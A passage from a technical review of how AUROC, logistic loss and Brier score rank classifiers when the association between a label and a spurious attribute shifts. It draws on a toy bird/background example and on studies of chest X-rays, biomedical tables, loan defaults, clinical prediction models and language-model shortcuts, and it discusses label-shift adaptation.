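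Logistic loss ranks a classifier that misidentifies 5% of birds above one that identifies every bird correctly but is far too confident in the labels. AUROC rankings cannot reverse in this way, because with balanced classes, flipping 1% of labels at random changes every AUROC from a to 0.98a + 0.01.

Flipped labels are a bigger problem for a reweighted sweep. If the labels are flipped after each bird has its background, a mislabelled waterbird on water counts as a landbird on water, which is a conflicting example. In a pool that had ρ = 0.9 before the flips, 8.3% of the apparently conflicting photographs are mislabelled, compared with 0.1% of the apparently aligned ones. Reweighting that pool to ρ = 0.1 therefore gives the mislabelled photographs much more weight. The always-right classifier with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 never uses the background, but its measured logistic loss rises from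 0.056 to 0.355, its Brier score rises from 0.010 to 0.074 and its AUROC falls from 0.990 to 0.925. Building each test set afresh with 1% of its labels flipped avoids this, as does flipping the labels before choosing the backgrounds.

### The chest X-ray experiment

The second experiment in the 2022 paper is the chest X-ray study from the previous section, in which the patient's sex is the possible shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Makar and colleagues report only AUROC for this experiment, so it cannot show whether the three measures agree.

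The rise in pneumonia cases from 30% to 50% follows from taking the probabilities in the paper literally. The follow-up by Makar and D'Amour, which uses the same X-ray data and code, suggests a different reading. It describes the training association as P(V=1|Y=1) = P(V=0|Y=0) = 0.9 and keeps the share of pneumonia at 30% in every test set. If the earlier experiment worked the same way, its 0.9 and 0.5 are values of P(V|Y), and P(Y) never changed. This reading seems more likely, since the family of shifts in the 2022 paper also holds P(Y) fixed. With P(V|Y) at 0.9 and 30% pneumonia, 79% of the women and 5% of the men in the training set would have pneumonia, compared with 90% and 10% under the literal reading.

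### Later studies of the same design

At least three later studies use this design. Makar is an author of all of them, so they are not independent of the first.

The follow-up has the cleanest sweep over X-rays. Makar and D'Amour chose 21,232 studies from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and left out women without pneumonia until sex predicted the label. They then built six test sets in which μ, the common value of P(V=1|Y=1) and P(V=0|Y=0), was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.95. Varying μ instead of ρ lets P(Y) stay at 30%. The losses are still linear and AUROC is still quadratic, but in μ instead of ρ.

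The experiment compares a plain network with networks trained using three kinds of MMD penalty. The plain network has the highest AUROC on the source, but its AUROC drops quickly as μ falls. The network with the weighted penalty has the best AUROC on the test sets least like the source. An unweighted penalty leads to reliance on sex in the opposite direction, as expected, since it would penalize even C. The fourth network has a separate penalty within each label. This should work in theory, but a training batch of 64 images includes on average only two of men with pneumonia, so the penalty is unreliable for the same reason that a sweep is noisy.

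For logistic loss, Makar and D'Amour report the difference between the highest and lowest values across the six test sets. Because the loss changes linearly across these sets, this difference is 0.85 times the absolute slope, apart from sampling noise, so it reflects both a network's reliance on sex and its confidence. As with AUROC, the plain network is the least robust by this measure and the network with the weighted penalty is the most robust. However, the range of losses shows only how much each network's performance varies, while the AUROC curves also show how good that performance is. The study does not report the Brier score.

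The error bars come from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test set, so they reflect variation from the choice of test examples but not from training. The study trained 30 models, one for each hyperparameter setting it lists. Training the models again could move the curves by more than the error bars show.

#### Two shortcuts, and a label with five grades

*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) extends the method to cases where the shortcuts are not known in advance. Its version of Waterbirds has two shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitate camera faults, along with ten attributes that affect the label but not the image. As in the first study, 1% of the labels are wrong. The procedure trains a network to predict all the attributes from the image, then tests which attributes the network's output depends on, given the label and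 the other attributes. It found both shortcuts in all ten simulations, while tests on the raw image did so in only one.

They then tested on the source, on a test set where the shortcuts were independent of the label, and on one where the correlations were reversed. They measured only AUROC, on which their method was the best under the reversed correlations and about as good as the others on the source. Ignoring the ten irrelevant attributes helped, because weights that have to balance twelve attributes are less stable.

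The second task is to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, again with black patches as the shortcut. The standard network's AUROC is 0.92 on the source, 0.82 under independence and 0.69 with the correlation reversed. The proposed method's is 0.91, 0.83 and 0.72. Zheng and Makar describe this as a vast improvement under the most severe shift, but the table supports a modest one at most. The difference under that shift is 0.03, and the reported uncertainties are 0.026 for their method and 0.009 for the standard network. Zheng and Makar call these standard errors in the text but standard deviations over ten simulations in the caption. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference would be about one standard error under the first description and more than three under the second.

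#### Language models in 2026

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent and most informative comparison of the measures. It tests six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence in which the user says the solution is correct, says it is incorrect or expresses uncertainty. In the second, the model decides whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender.

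The models learned from data with a strong correlation. For example, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The three test sets kept this association, removed it or reversed it, always with balanced classes. Each used the same 2,600 solutions or 582 biographies, with the opinions or genders changed as needed. Reversing the association solves the shortage of conflicting examples by raising their number from 30 to 552 of the 582 biographies. However, another language model had to rewrite some of the biographies, which could leave traces. To limit the effect of any traces, Matton and colleagues edited the same number of texts in each class.

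On the biographies, the models fine-tuned on both the texts and the labels have an average AUROC of 0.988 with the training association, 0.747 without it and 0.271 with it reversed. The second drop is twice as large as the first. The parabola through these three values has a coefficient of −0.58 on ρ², almost the same as M's −0.6, so the slow start and steep end of M's curve also occur outside the toy example.

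The proposed remedy keeps the trained model unchanged. It creates a version of each text for every value of the shortcut and averages the model's predictions across the versions. For M, this means averaging the predictions for each bird on both backgrounds. A bird that looks like a waterbird gets 0.973 on water and 0.308 on land, for an average of 0.640. One that looks like a landbird gets an average of 0.360. The averaged predictions no longer depend on the background and have the same AUROC as C, 0.800, at every ρ. However, they are underconfident, with a logistic loss of 0.561 and a Brier score of 0.185, compared with 0.500 and 0.160 for C.

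Matton and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, any fixed weights give the same AUROC as the best shortcut-invariant classifier, but usually the wrong probabilities. The right weights vary with the text because they are the probabilities of each shortcut value in training, given the relevant content. For M and a bird that looks like a waterbird, these are 0.74 for water and 0.26 for land, and the weighted average is 0.8, which matches C. A method called model weighting estimates these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text.

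These are some of the results for the mathematics task with the correlation reversed, averaged over the six models fine-tuned on both texts and labels:

| Method | AUROC | Logistic loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 2.937 | 5.9% |
| Calibration within each opinion | 0.436 | 0.715 | 49.6% |
| Always insert "unsure" | 0.700 | 1.570 | 51.3% |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.718 | 51.9% |
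| Model weighting | 0.745 | 0.652 | 61.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.670 | 57.1% |

Logistic loss and AUROC both rank the uncorrected model last and model weighting first, but they disagree sharply about the methods in between. Calibration within each opinion ranks solutions worse than chance, while always inserting "unsure" has an AUROC of 0.700. Yet calibration within each opinion has less than half the logistic loss of always inserting "unsure".

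The theory explains this result. In training, the "unsure" sentence accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions and only 2.5% of the incorrect ones. An ideal classifier for the training data would therefore add ln(0.475/0.025) = 2.94 to the log-odds of "correct" whenever a text contained that sentence. Adding 2.94 to every text's log-odds makes the probabilities far too high but doesn't change their order. The same shift would raise C's logistic loss from 0.500 to 1.158 and leave its AUROC at 0.800. The theory also predicts the equal AUROCs of the two fixed-weight methods in the table.

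Equal weights give a logistic loss of 0.718, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5 for every example. The AUROC of 0.700 does not show this.

The published averages for the fine-tuned models cover two tasks and two kinds of fine-tuning. Comparing methods within each of these four settings gives 181 pairs with different AUROCs. In 21 of these pairs, none of which includes the uncorrected model, the method with the higher AUROC also has the higher logistic loss. Both measures show that the shortcut does serious harm, but they sometimes differ on which correction works best. Some of these differences are small, and each model had only one training run per setting. Matton and colleagues report a calibration error but not the Brier score.

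The gap between ranking quality and probability quality is even wider for models without fine-tuning. On the reversed biographies, equal weights give an AUROC of 0.792 but a logistic loss of 1.734. Every method tested in this setting has a logistic loss above 1.7, about two and a half times the loss from always predicting 0.5, even though most rank the biographies well.

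## How often the measures disagree on other real data

Few studies change P(Y|V) on purpose and score the same models on all three measures. More often, researchers compare the measures on ordinary test data, or on data that changed for reasons outside their control. Their results give some idea of how often the measures disagree, and which changes affect AUROC and which affect calibration.

### Medical datasets without a designed shift

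Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, tested 23 models on biomedical tables of clinical, genetic and molecular measurements. For the 48 datasets with a yes-or-no label, they compared the models' ranking by AUROC with their rankings by logistic loss, the Brier score, the area under the precision-recall curve and expected calibration error. The area under the precision-recall curve, like AUROC, measures how well a model ranks examples. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the predictions into 15 bins.

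The training and test examples came from the same dataset each time. Some splits put related patients or similar molecules all in training or all in test, which can make the test examples slightly different from the training examples, but nobody altered the association between the label and an attribute.

| Agreement with the AUROC ranking | Precision-recall area | Logistic loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
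|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation, all 48 datasets | 0.926 | 0.608 | 0.674 | 0.130 |
| Datasets with a different top model | 19 | 28 | 26 | 44 |
| Median rank correlation, 25 balanced datasets | 0.949 | 0.705 | 0.774 | 0.166 |
| Median rank correlation, 23 imbalanced datasets | 0.917 | 0.489 | 0.498 | 0.087 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The study also reports Kendall's rank correlation, which can be converted into the share of model pairs that two measures rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, that share on the median dataset is about 27% for AUROC and logistic loss, and about 24% for AUROC and the Brier score.

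Counting how often the top model changes probably overstates how much the measures disagree. The top model changes on 19 datasets even when AUROC is replaced by the area under the precision-recall curve, and the leading models perform similarly. Across all 94 datasets in the benchmark, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the ten best models. They do not report how often the model with the highest AUROC changes on a fresh test set from the same source, which would be a useful comparison.

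They also chose each model's settings by AUROC, which doesn't measure how accurate the probabilities are. This may have hurt some models more than others. XGBoost's average rank worsens from 13.4 on AUROC to 15.7 on logistic loss and 17.1 on the Brier score, while the support vector machine's improves from 12.3 to 7.8 and 9.0. Their average ranks on calibration error, 16.2 and 8.5, suggest that calibration explains much of the difference. Tuning on logistic loss might have narrowed it.

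Logistic loss and the Brier score agree much better with each other than with AUROC. When the 23 models are ranked by average position, the rank correlation between the two losses is 0.90, compared with about 0.75 between either loss and AUROC.

Agreement with AUROC is lower on imbalanced data, perhaps because good ranking can lower the losses only slightly. If 5% of examples are positive, predicting 0.05 for every example already gives a Brier score of 0.0475. A modest calibration error can cancel the benefit of a better ranking.

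### A rise in loan defaults

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict defaults on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013. They then tested the models on other loans from 2013 and on loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% in 2013 to 23.3% in 2016.

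| Model | AUROC, 2013 | AUROC, 2016 | Brier score, 2013 | Brier score, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.6524 | 0.6592 | 0.1268 | 0.1751 |
| Logistic regression | 0.6365 | 0.6534 | 0.1278 | 0.1747 |
| Random forest | 0.6121 | 0.6222 | 0.1304 | 0.1798 |

AUROC did not fall for any model, while the Brier score worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. Shoeibi and colleagues attribute the worse Brier scores to the higher default rate and to predicted probabilities that no longer matched it. To check this, they added one constant to all of a model's log-odds so that its average prediction equalled the 2016 default rate. Expected calibration error fell from 0.071–0.081 to 0.005–0.029. Adding a single constant is also the right correction for plain label shift, but not for a change in P(Y|V). The constant depends on the 2016 outcomes, so it serves only as a diagnosis.

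Most of the rise in the Brier score would have occurred even with perfect calibration. Predicting each year's true default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.132 in 2013 and 0.179 in 2016, a rise of 0.047. Underestimating every risk by 7.7 percentage points, the gap between the two default rates, adds only 0.006 to the score.

The same thing happened in reverse when Shoeibi and colleagues trained on debt-consolidation loans and tested on credit-card loans, which had a default rate of 13.2%. AUROC hardly changed from the 2013 baseline, but the Brier score improved by 0.015 to 0.016. The Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the true default rate would have improved by 0.017.

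Comparing models on the same loans removes the effect of differing default rates. On the 2016 loans, gradient boosting is better than logistic regression by 0.006 on AUROC but worse by 0.0004 on the Brier score. This disagreement is too small to matter to a lender.

The cause of the higher default rate is unknown. The dataset contains only loans with a final outcome and does not give their length. If many good loans from 2016 were still being repaid, their absence would inflate the default rate. To check what their audit could detect, Shoeibi and colleagues also relabelled some of the 2016 loans according to an artificial rule. The audit clearly detected only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, and only for the random forests. It could therefore have missed a moderate change in how some attribute relates to default. Shoeibi and colleagues did not report logistic loss.

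### Causal direction

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) argues that whether AUROC or calibration remains stable under a shift may depend on the direction of causation between the features and the outcome. Case-mix is the mix of patients that a clinic sees. The paper defines a shift in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

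| Causal structure | Example | What shifts | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome causes features | Pneumonia and temperature | P(Y) | Stable | Changes |
| Features cause outcome | Age and survival | P(X) | Changes | Stable |
| A third factor causes both | Yellow fingers and lung cancer | The third factor | Can change | Can change |

When the outcome causes the features, the shift is label shift, which leaves AUROC unchanged. When the features cause the outcome, P(Y|X) stays fixed, so a model that gives the true probability for every input will still do so after the shift. But a model that is calibrated only because its errors cancel out on average can lose that calibration when the mix of inputs changes.

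When a confounder affects both X and Y, a change in its distribution can change both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). Suppose that 60% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 60%, the cancer rate among people without yellow fingers rises from 1.8% to 4.4%, so probabilities estimated before the change are too low for this group. The AUROC of yellow fingers as a predictor of lung cancer falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

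Van Amsterdam simulated the two simpler cases in screening, general practice and hospital settings. In the diagnostic simulation, the disease shifts a normally distributed test result upwards by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 at every prevalence. But a model trained in screening, where 20% of patients have the disease, predicts a 20% probability for hospital patients whose true probability is 50%.

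In the prognostic simulation, each patient has a true risk that the model can learn. The model stays calibrated, but the AUROC of the true risks is 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. The average risk is one in three in both general practice and hospital, so the AUROC differs between those two only because hospital patients' risks are less spread out, which makes the patients harder to rank.

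#### The test on published models

To test the theory, van Amsterdam used data from a published review of cardiovascular prediction models, with 1,170 usable external validations (tests on new patients) of 342 models. For each validation, he divided the change in AUROC by the amount by which the model's original AUROC exceeded chance. If diagnostic models predict causes from effects and prognostic models predict effects from causes, this relative change should vary more among prognostic models. Its variance was 8.2 times as high among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

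Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. Some models were therefore tested more than once, and a few unusual results could change the ratio a lot. Differences in sample size could also affect it, because small validations give noisier AUROCs. The review had no calibration figures, so half of the theory went untested. Van Amsterdam concedes that many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, alongside its symptoms.

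Other prognostic studies give mixed support. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men as the prediction date moved later, while calibration worsened only slightly. AUROC probably fell because high-risk people had already had their events and left the group, which fits the theory well.

Conversely, AUROC can stay stable while calibration worsens. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes models of kidney injury in hospital patients that increasingly overestimated the risk over nine years, while their AUROC stayed near 0.75. EuroSCORE's average predicted mortality after heart surgery rose from 5.6% to 7.6% by the end of the study, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional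 Shifts* (2026) reports that calibration for liver metastases varied substantially between hospitals' patient groups.

The theorem assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed, so these results do not refute it. They suggest that the assumption often fails in prognosis, for example because treatment improves or an unmeasured cause becomes more common. It may also have failed in the loan data, where AUROC was stable and calibration was not, even though a borrower's circumstances come before the default.

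The resulting miscalibration can be severe. According to the 2024 article *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, six existing models had AUROCs of 0.768 to 0.789 on Norwegian data, but five of them had Brier scores no better than that of a constant forecast of the average risk.

*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) shows that calibration error can lose its advantage over AUROC and the Brier score as a guide to the best model when the shift is larger. The paper estimates how much climate change affects the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California by giving models weather data from different climates. It compares 25 combinations of model and calibration method in simulations where the true risks are known. For the mild shift to a pre-industrial climate, the error in the estimated effect had a median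 correlation of 0.19 with AUROC, 0.43 with a rescaled Brier score and 0.76 with calibration error. For the severe shift to a hot climate at the end of this century, the three correlations were 0.36, 0.32 and 0.36.

#### How the theory applies to a change in P(Y|V)

The bird problem is closest to the case with a confounder, because some common factor links the species to the background. It differs in that the species also affects the photograph directly. M's AUROC and calibration both get worse as ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which the theory allows. C's AUROC and calibration stay the same, so the causal graph alone does not determine whether a particular classifier gets worse.

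C's AUROC and calibration both stay stable even when the association between bird and background reverses completely, so C is also an exception to van Amsterdam's advice on reading validation results. He argues that if both are stable, the settings were probably too similar for a meaningful test, and that stability in only one of them is better evidence of robustness. When P(Y|V) shifts, however, a robust classifier should keep both stable, provided the researcher has checked separately that the association changed.

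### Benchmarks with spurious correlations

An older benchmark, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to testing a change in P(Y|V). It compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds, using more than 10,000 trained models. Its main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst.

They found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. A class's precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct. M and C show how this can happen. At ρ = 0.9, M has 90% precision for both kinds of bird but gets every conflicting photograph wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. C has 80% on both measures. At ρ = 0.5, M's precision drops to 50% while C's stays at 80%, so C is better on both. In this example, the trade-off exists only while the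 test set keeps the association that makes the shortcut useful.

Yang and colleagues also count calibration error among the trade-offs because it is negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation, taken literally, means that the two improve together.

Their results on when to stop training bear more directly on the three measures. For each model, they picked the stopping point with the best value of some measure on validation data, without using the attribute. They then calculated how much worst-group accuracy this lost on the test set, compared with the best possible stopping point. These are the average losses in percentage points for the four datasets that they class as having spurious correlations, and for all eight datasets with two classes:

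| Dataset | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by logistic loss | Chosen by Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 12.2 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 10.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| All eight two-class datasets | 7.9 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

AUROC was the better guide on average, but not on every dataset, and the results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points for logistic loss on Waterbirds. The losses may do badly partly because they favour probabilities that fit the validation data, including any class imbalance, and a model with such probabilities can miss most of a rare class. Choosing the stopping point with the best accuracy in the worse of the two classes is a much simpler rule, and it lost only 2.4 points. The experiment shows which measure helps to find a model with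 high worst-group accuracy, but not how the three measures would change if P(Y|V) changed.

None of these studies shows how often to expect the measures to disagree after P(Y|V) changes. On the median TabBioMed dataset, which had no designed shift, AUROC and logistic loss disagreed on about 27% of model pairs. They disagreed on only 12% of method pairs in the language-model experiments of Matton and colleagues, which did change P(Y|V). The two figures are not comparable, because the language-model experiments compared correction methods that varied widely in quality. Movahhedrad and colleagues showed that AUROC rankings can also reverse when only the mix of groups changes. Measuring the effect of the shift itself would require counting disagreements among the same models at several values of ρ. Among the toy classifiers M, C and O, AUROC and logistic loss rank no pair in opposite orders at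 ρ = 0.9, one pair at 0.7, one at 0.5 and none at 0.1, so disagreement need not grow with the size of the shift.

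## Scoring a classifier before and after it is adapted to the new distribution

Most of the comparisons so far scored each classifier as trained. Someone who knows or can estimate how the target distribution differs from the source can correct the classifier's probabilities before using them, and this can change which classifier scores better. At ρ = 0.1, M does worse than C on all three measures before correction and better on all three afterwards. Anyone reporting a comparison should therefore state whether they scored the classifiers before or after correction, and what information about the target the correction used.

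### Correcting for plain label shift

Let π_s and π_t be P(Y=1) on the source and on the target. If only the class balance has changed, Bayes' rule gives

target log-odds = source log-odds + ln(π_t/(1−π_t)) − ln(π_s/(1−π_s))

Every example gets the same adjustment. If the outputs were calibrated on the source, the adjusted outputs are calibrated on the target, so both proper scores improve. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) points out that AUROC stays the same because the adjustment is strictly increasing.

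For example, suppose the share of waterbirds falls from half to a tenth and the background carries no information. The correction subtracts 2.20 from C's log-odds, which changes its outputs from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.308 and 0.027. C's logistic loss falls from 0.500 to 0.252 and its Brier score from 0.160 to 0.075, while its AUROC stays at 0.800.

M has the same two losses at ρ = 0.9, but its AUROC is 0.954. In both cases the classifier combines the bird's appearance with a clue that is right nine times in ten. Under plain label shift, the clue is that the bird is probably a landbird. This is the same for every photograph, so it can't help rank one above another. M's clue is the background, which differs between photographs and so can help rank them.

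The correction does not remove existing miscalibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues show that it leaves the size of an error in the log-odds unchanged, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. In the same example, the correction lowers O's output from 0.99 to 0.917, but the true frequency is now 0.308, so the error in the probability grows from 0.19 to 0.61. O's logistic loss improves from 0.929 to 0.591, which is still more than twice C's.

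The new share of positives is not enough to choose a correction, because different kinds of shift can produce the same share. At ρ = 0.1 half of the photographs still show waterbirds, so the formula adds zero and M keeps its logistic loss of 1.508. Tasche's results provide a check for plain label shift that needs no target labels. One can calculate the AUROC that the corrected outputs would have on the target if they were true probabilities. If this implied AUROC differs from the source AUROC, the shift cannot be plain label shift. For M at ρ = 0.1 the implied AUROC is 0.819, compared with 0.954 on the source, so the check correctly rules out plain label shift.

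### Correcting for a change in P(Y|V)

When P(Y|V) changes and V is known for every example, the same formula works within each group, using that group's share of positives. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves this for demographic groups, and *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) derives an equivalent formula for data from different sites. The adjustment differs between groups, so the overall AUROC can change, as it did when O was recalibrated separately for water and land.

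To adapt M from ρ = 0.9 to ρ = 0.1, one subtracts 4.39 from the log-odds of every photograph with water and adds 4.39 for every photograph with land. M's outputs of 0.973, 0.692, 0.308 and 0.027 become 0.308, 0.027, 0.973 and 0.692. With the correct adjustment for each test set, M's scores are:

| ρ | Logistic loss, adapted M | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.954 |
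| 0.7 | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.864 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.864 |
| 0.1 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.954 |

Adapted M matches C on all three measures at ρ = 0.5 and beats it at every other value of ρ. It outputs the true frequency of waterbirds given everything in the photograph, so no other classifier can have a better expected score on any of the three measures. At ρ = 0.7, unadapted M has a higher AUROC than C but worse logistic loss and Brier score, while adapted M is better than C on all three.

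The adapted losses lie on a curve instead of a straight line because the classifier changes with ρ. Each is the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve at that ρ, so the line of every fixed classifier lies on or above the curve. M's line touches it at ρ = 0.9, and C's flat line touches it at ρ = 0.5.

Adapting C by adding the background's log-odds to its outputs gives exactly the same classifier as adapting M, because M and C differ only in the association they assume between bird and background. At ρ = 0.9 or 0.1, adapting O in the same way gives a logistic loss of 0.591 and an AUROC of 0.928, compared with an AUROC of 0.954 for adapted M and C. AUROC distinguishes O from C only after adaptation, when O's confidence affects how it ranks examples. At ρ = 0.9 the background should outweigh the bird's appearance, but it changes the log-odds by only 2.20, while O gives appearance a weight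 of 4.60.

### Estimating the new association without labels

In practice, the target labels are usually missing and V often is too. The method of Sun and colleagues, test-time label-shift adaptation, needs labels for Y and V only on the source. It has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the pair (Y, V), so that each photograph gets a probability for each of the four cells. Sun and colleagues train it as if the cells were equally common, which discourages reliance on the shortcut, and then restore the source proportions.
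2. Calibrate the four probabilities on held-out source data, using one temperature for all the cells and a separate constant for each.
3. Estimate the share of each cell in the target from unlabelled photographs by expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting from the source shares, EM calculates every photograph's four probabilities, averages them over all the photographs to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle.
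4. Reweight each photograph's probabilities by the ratio of the new shares to the old ones:

P_t(y, v | x) ∝ P_s(y, v | x) · P_t(y, v) / P_s(y, v)

The four results are rescaled to add up to 1, and the new probability of a waterbird is the sum over the two cells with Y = 1.

Unlabelled photographs are informative because they show how often each appearance occurs with each background. On the source, where ρ = 0.9, 74% of the birds on water look like waterbirds, but only 26% do at ρ = 0.1. Averaging M's source probabilities over the new photographs with water gives a first estimate that 77% of those birds are waterbirds. Further rounds of EM lower the estimate to 57%, 41% and 30%, and it converges on the correct 10%.

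#### Falling, flat and U-shaped curves

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and could use colour as a shortcut. They trained it on data in which colour and label were strongly associated, then tested it on 21 distributions, ranging from complete correlation between the two to complete correlation in the opposite direction. EM used batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images. They measured performance only by AUROC.

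The AUROC of a network trained in the usual way fell steadily as the test association moved away from the training one. Networks trained to ignore colour had nearly flat AUROC curves. The adapted networks had U-shaped curves, which matched the better of the flat curves where colour and label were independent and were higher on both sides. The curves for the toy classifiers M, C and adapted M have the same three shapes. The adapted network came closer to an oracle version that used the true cell shares when batches had 512 images than when they had 64.

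The results were similar on CheXpert chest X-rays, where the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and V was the patient's sex. A simple classifier could identify sex from numerical summaries of the X-rays more reliably than it could identify effusion (AUROC 0.973 versus 0.861). Using raw images instead of these summaries lowered every method's AUROC but hardly changed how the methods compared.

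These experiments are good evidence that adaptation can improve the ranking when only P(Y,V) changes. They do not show whether the adapted probabilities are accurate, because Sun and colleagues did not report logistic loss or the Brier score for them.

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on four standard benchmarks and found that adaptation did not always help. It raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 93.2% to 95.2% and made little difference on two other datasets. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, it scored 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. They suggest that ordinary training did well there because it suits the largest cell, which was even more common in the test set.

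*Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age. On skin-cancer images and chest X-rays from new sites, the method matched or outperformed invariant methods on F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold. The share of melanomas ranged from almost none to 40% across the skin-cancer training sites, so some of the gain may come from correcting P(Y) rather than the association.

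### When the estimate is wrong

The estimated share of waterbirds on water has a standard error of about 0.13 with 64 unlabelled photographs from the toy target at ρ = 0.1, half of them with water, and about 0.05 with 512. Logistic loss, Brier score and AUROC penalise errors in this estimate by different amounts.

Suppose a user adapts M to ρ = 0.7. Its scores then depend on the true value of ρ:

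| True ρ | Logistic loss, M adapted to 0.7 | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.864 |
| 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.180 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.669 | 0.216 | 0.736 |

At ρ = 0.5 both losses are worse than C's, but the AUROC is the same. The bird's appearance still determines most of the ranking, and the background only breaks ties, which it does correctly half the time. Matching C's AUROC at independence is therefore weak evidence that the adapted probabilities are right. At ρ = 0.3 the estimate has the wrong direction, and all three measures are worse than C's.

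Adaptation can still outperform invariance when ρ is moderately overestimated. The version adapted to ρ = 0.7 has a lower logistic loss than C whenever the true ρ is above 0.60.

Poor calibration also distorts EM's estimate. Suppose the network treats appearance as 99% reliable, as O does, when it is only 80% reliable. At ρ = 0.1, 26% of the birds on water look like waterbirds, and the network counts almost all of them as waterbirds. EM then estimates the share as 0.26 instead of 0.10, however many photographs it uses.

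When Sun and colleagues left out the calibration step on CheXpert, every method's AUROC fell and varied more between runs. A large gap also opened between the adapted network and the oracle, which suggests that calibration mainly helps estimate the cell shares. Recalibrating a single output would not normally change AUROC, but here the final probability is the sum of two cell probabilities, so their sizes can affect how examples are ranked.

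*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes an estimator that relies on a weaker condition than EM does. It requires only that the most probable label be right after the adjustment for the new class shares. This may give better estimates of the shares when calibration is poor, but the individual probabilities could still be wrong, and logistic loss and the Brier score would penalise those errors.

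Reweighting a classifier's outputs cannot change a probability of exactly zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) studies classifiers that first narrow the possible labels to a candidate set and give all the others a probability of zero. In a simulation with calibrated probabilities, EM estimated the new class shares almost as well as counting the true labels did, provided the candidate set always contained the true label. The estimates became steadily worse as the sets omitted the true label more often.

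All of this assumes that P(X|Y,V) has stayed the same. If the target photographs come from a different camera, EM still returns four shares, but they may partly reflect the camera. Sun and colleagues warn that if the labels change meaning or become noisier, the adaptation may similarly absorb that change and bias the results. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, also stresses that the right technique depends on the type of shift. He proves that calibrating a classifier, estimating class shares and predicting accuracy under a shift are equivalent problems, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two.

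### Invariance or adaptation

Veitch and colleagues give a worst-case argument for invariance. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same had V been different, all else equal, and C meets this condition.

In the toy problem, C is the Bayes classifier at ρ = 0.5, so no classifier can have a logistic loss below 0.500 there. Every classifier's worst loss over the family is therefore at least 0.500. C's loss is 0.500 throughout the family, so C is the best worst-case choice on logistic loss. The same reasoning applies to the Brier score and AUROC.

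Veitch and colleagues prove a general version for squared error and cross-entropy. In the anti-causal setting, the invariant classifier with the lowest source loss also has the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier, under these conditions:

- The causal graph and P(Y) are the same on every target.
- The association between Y and V is purely spurious.
- Every value of V in the data occurs with at least two different labels.

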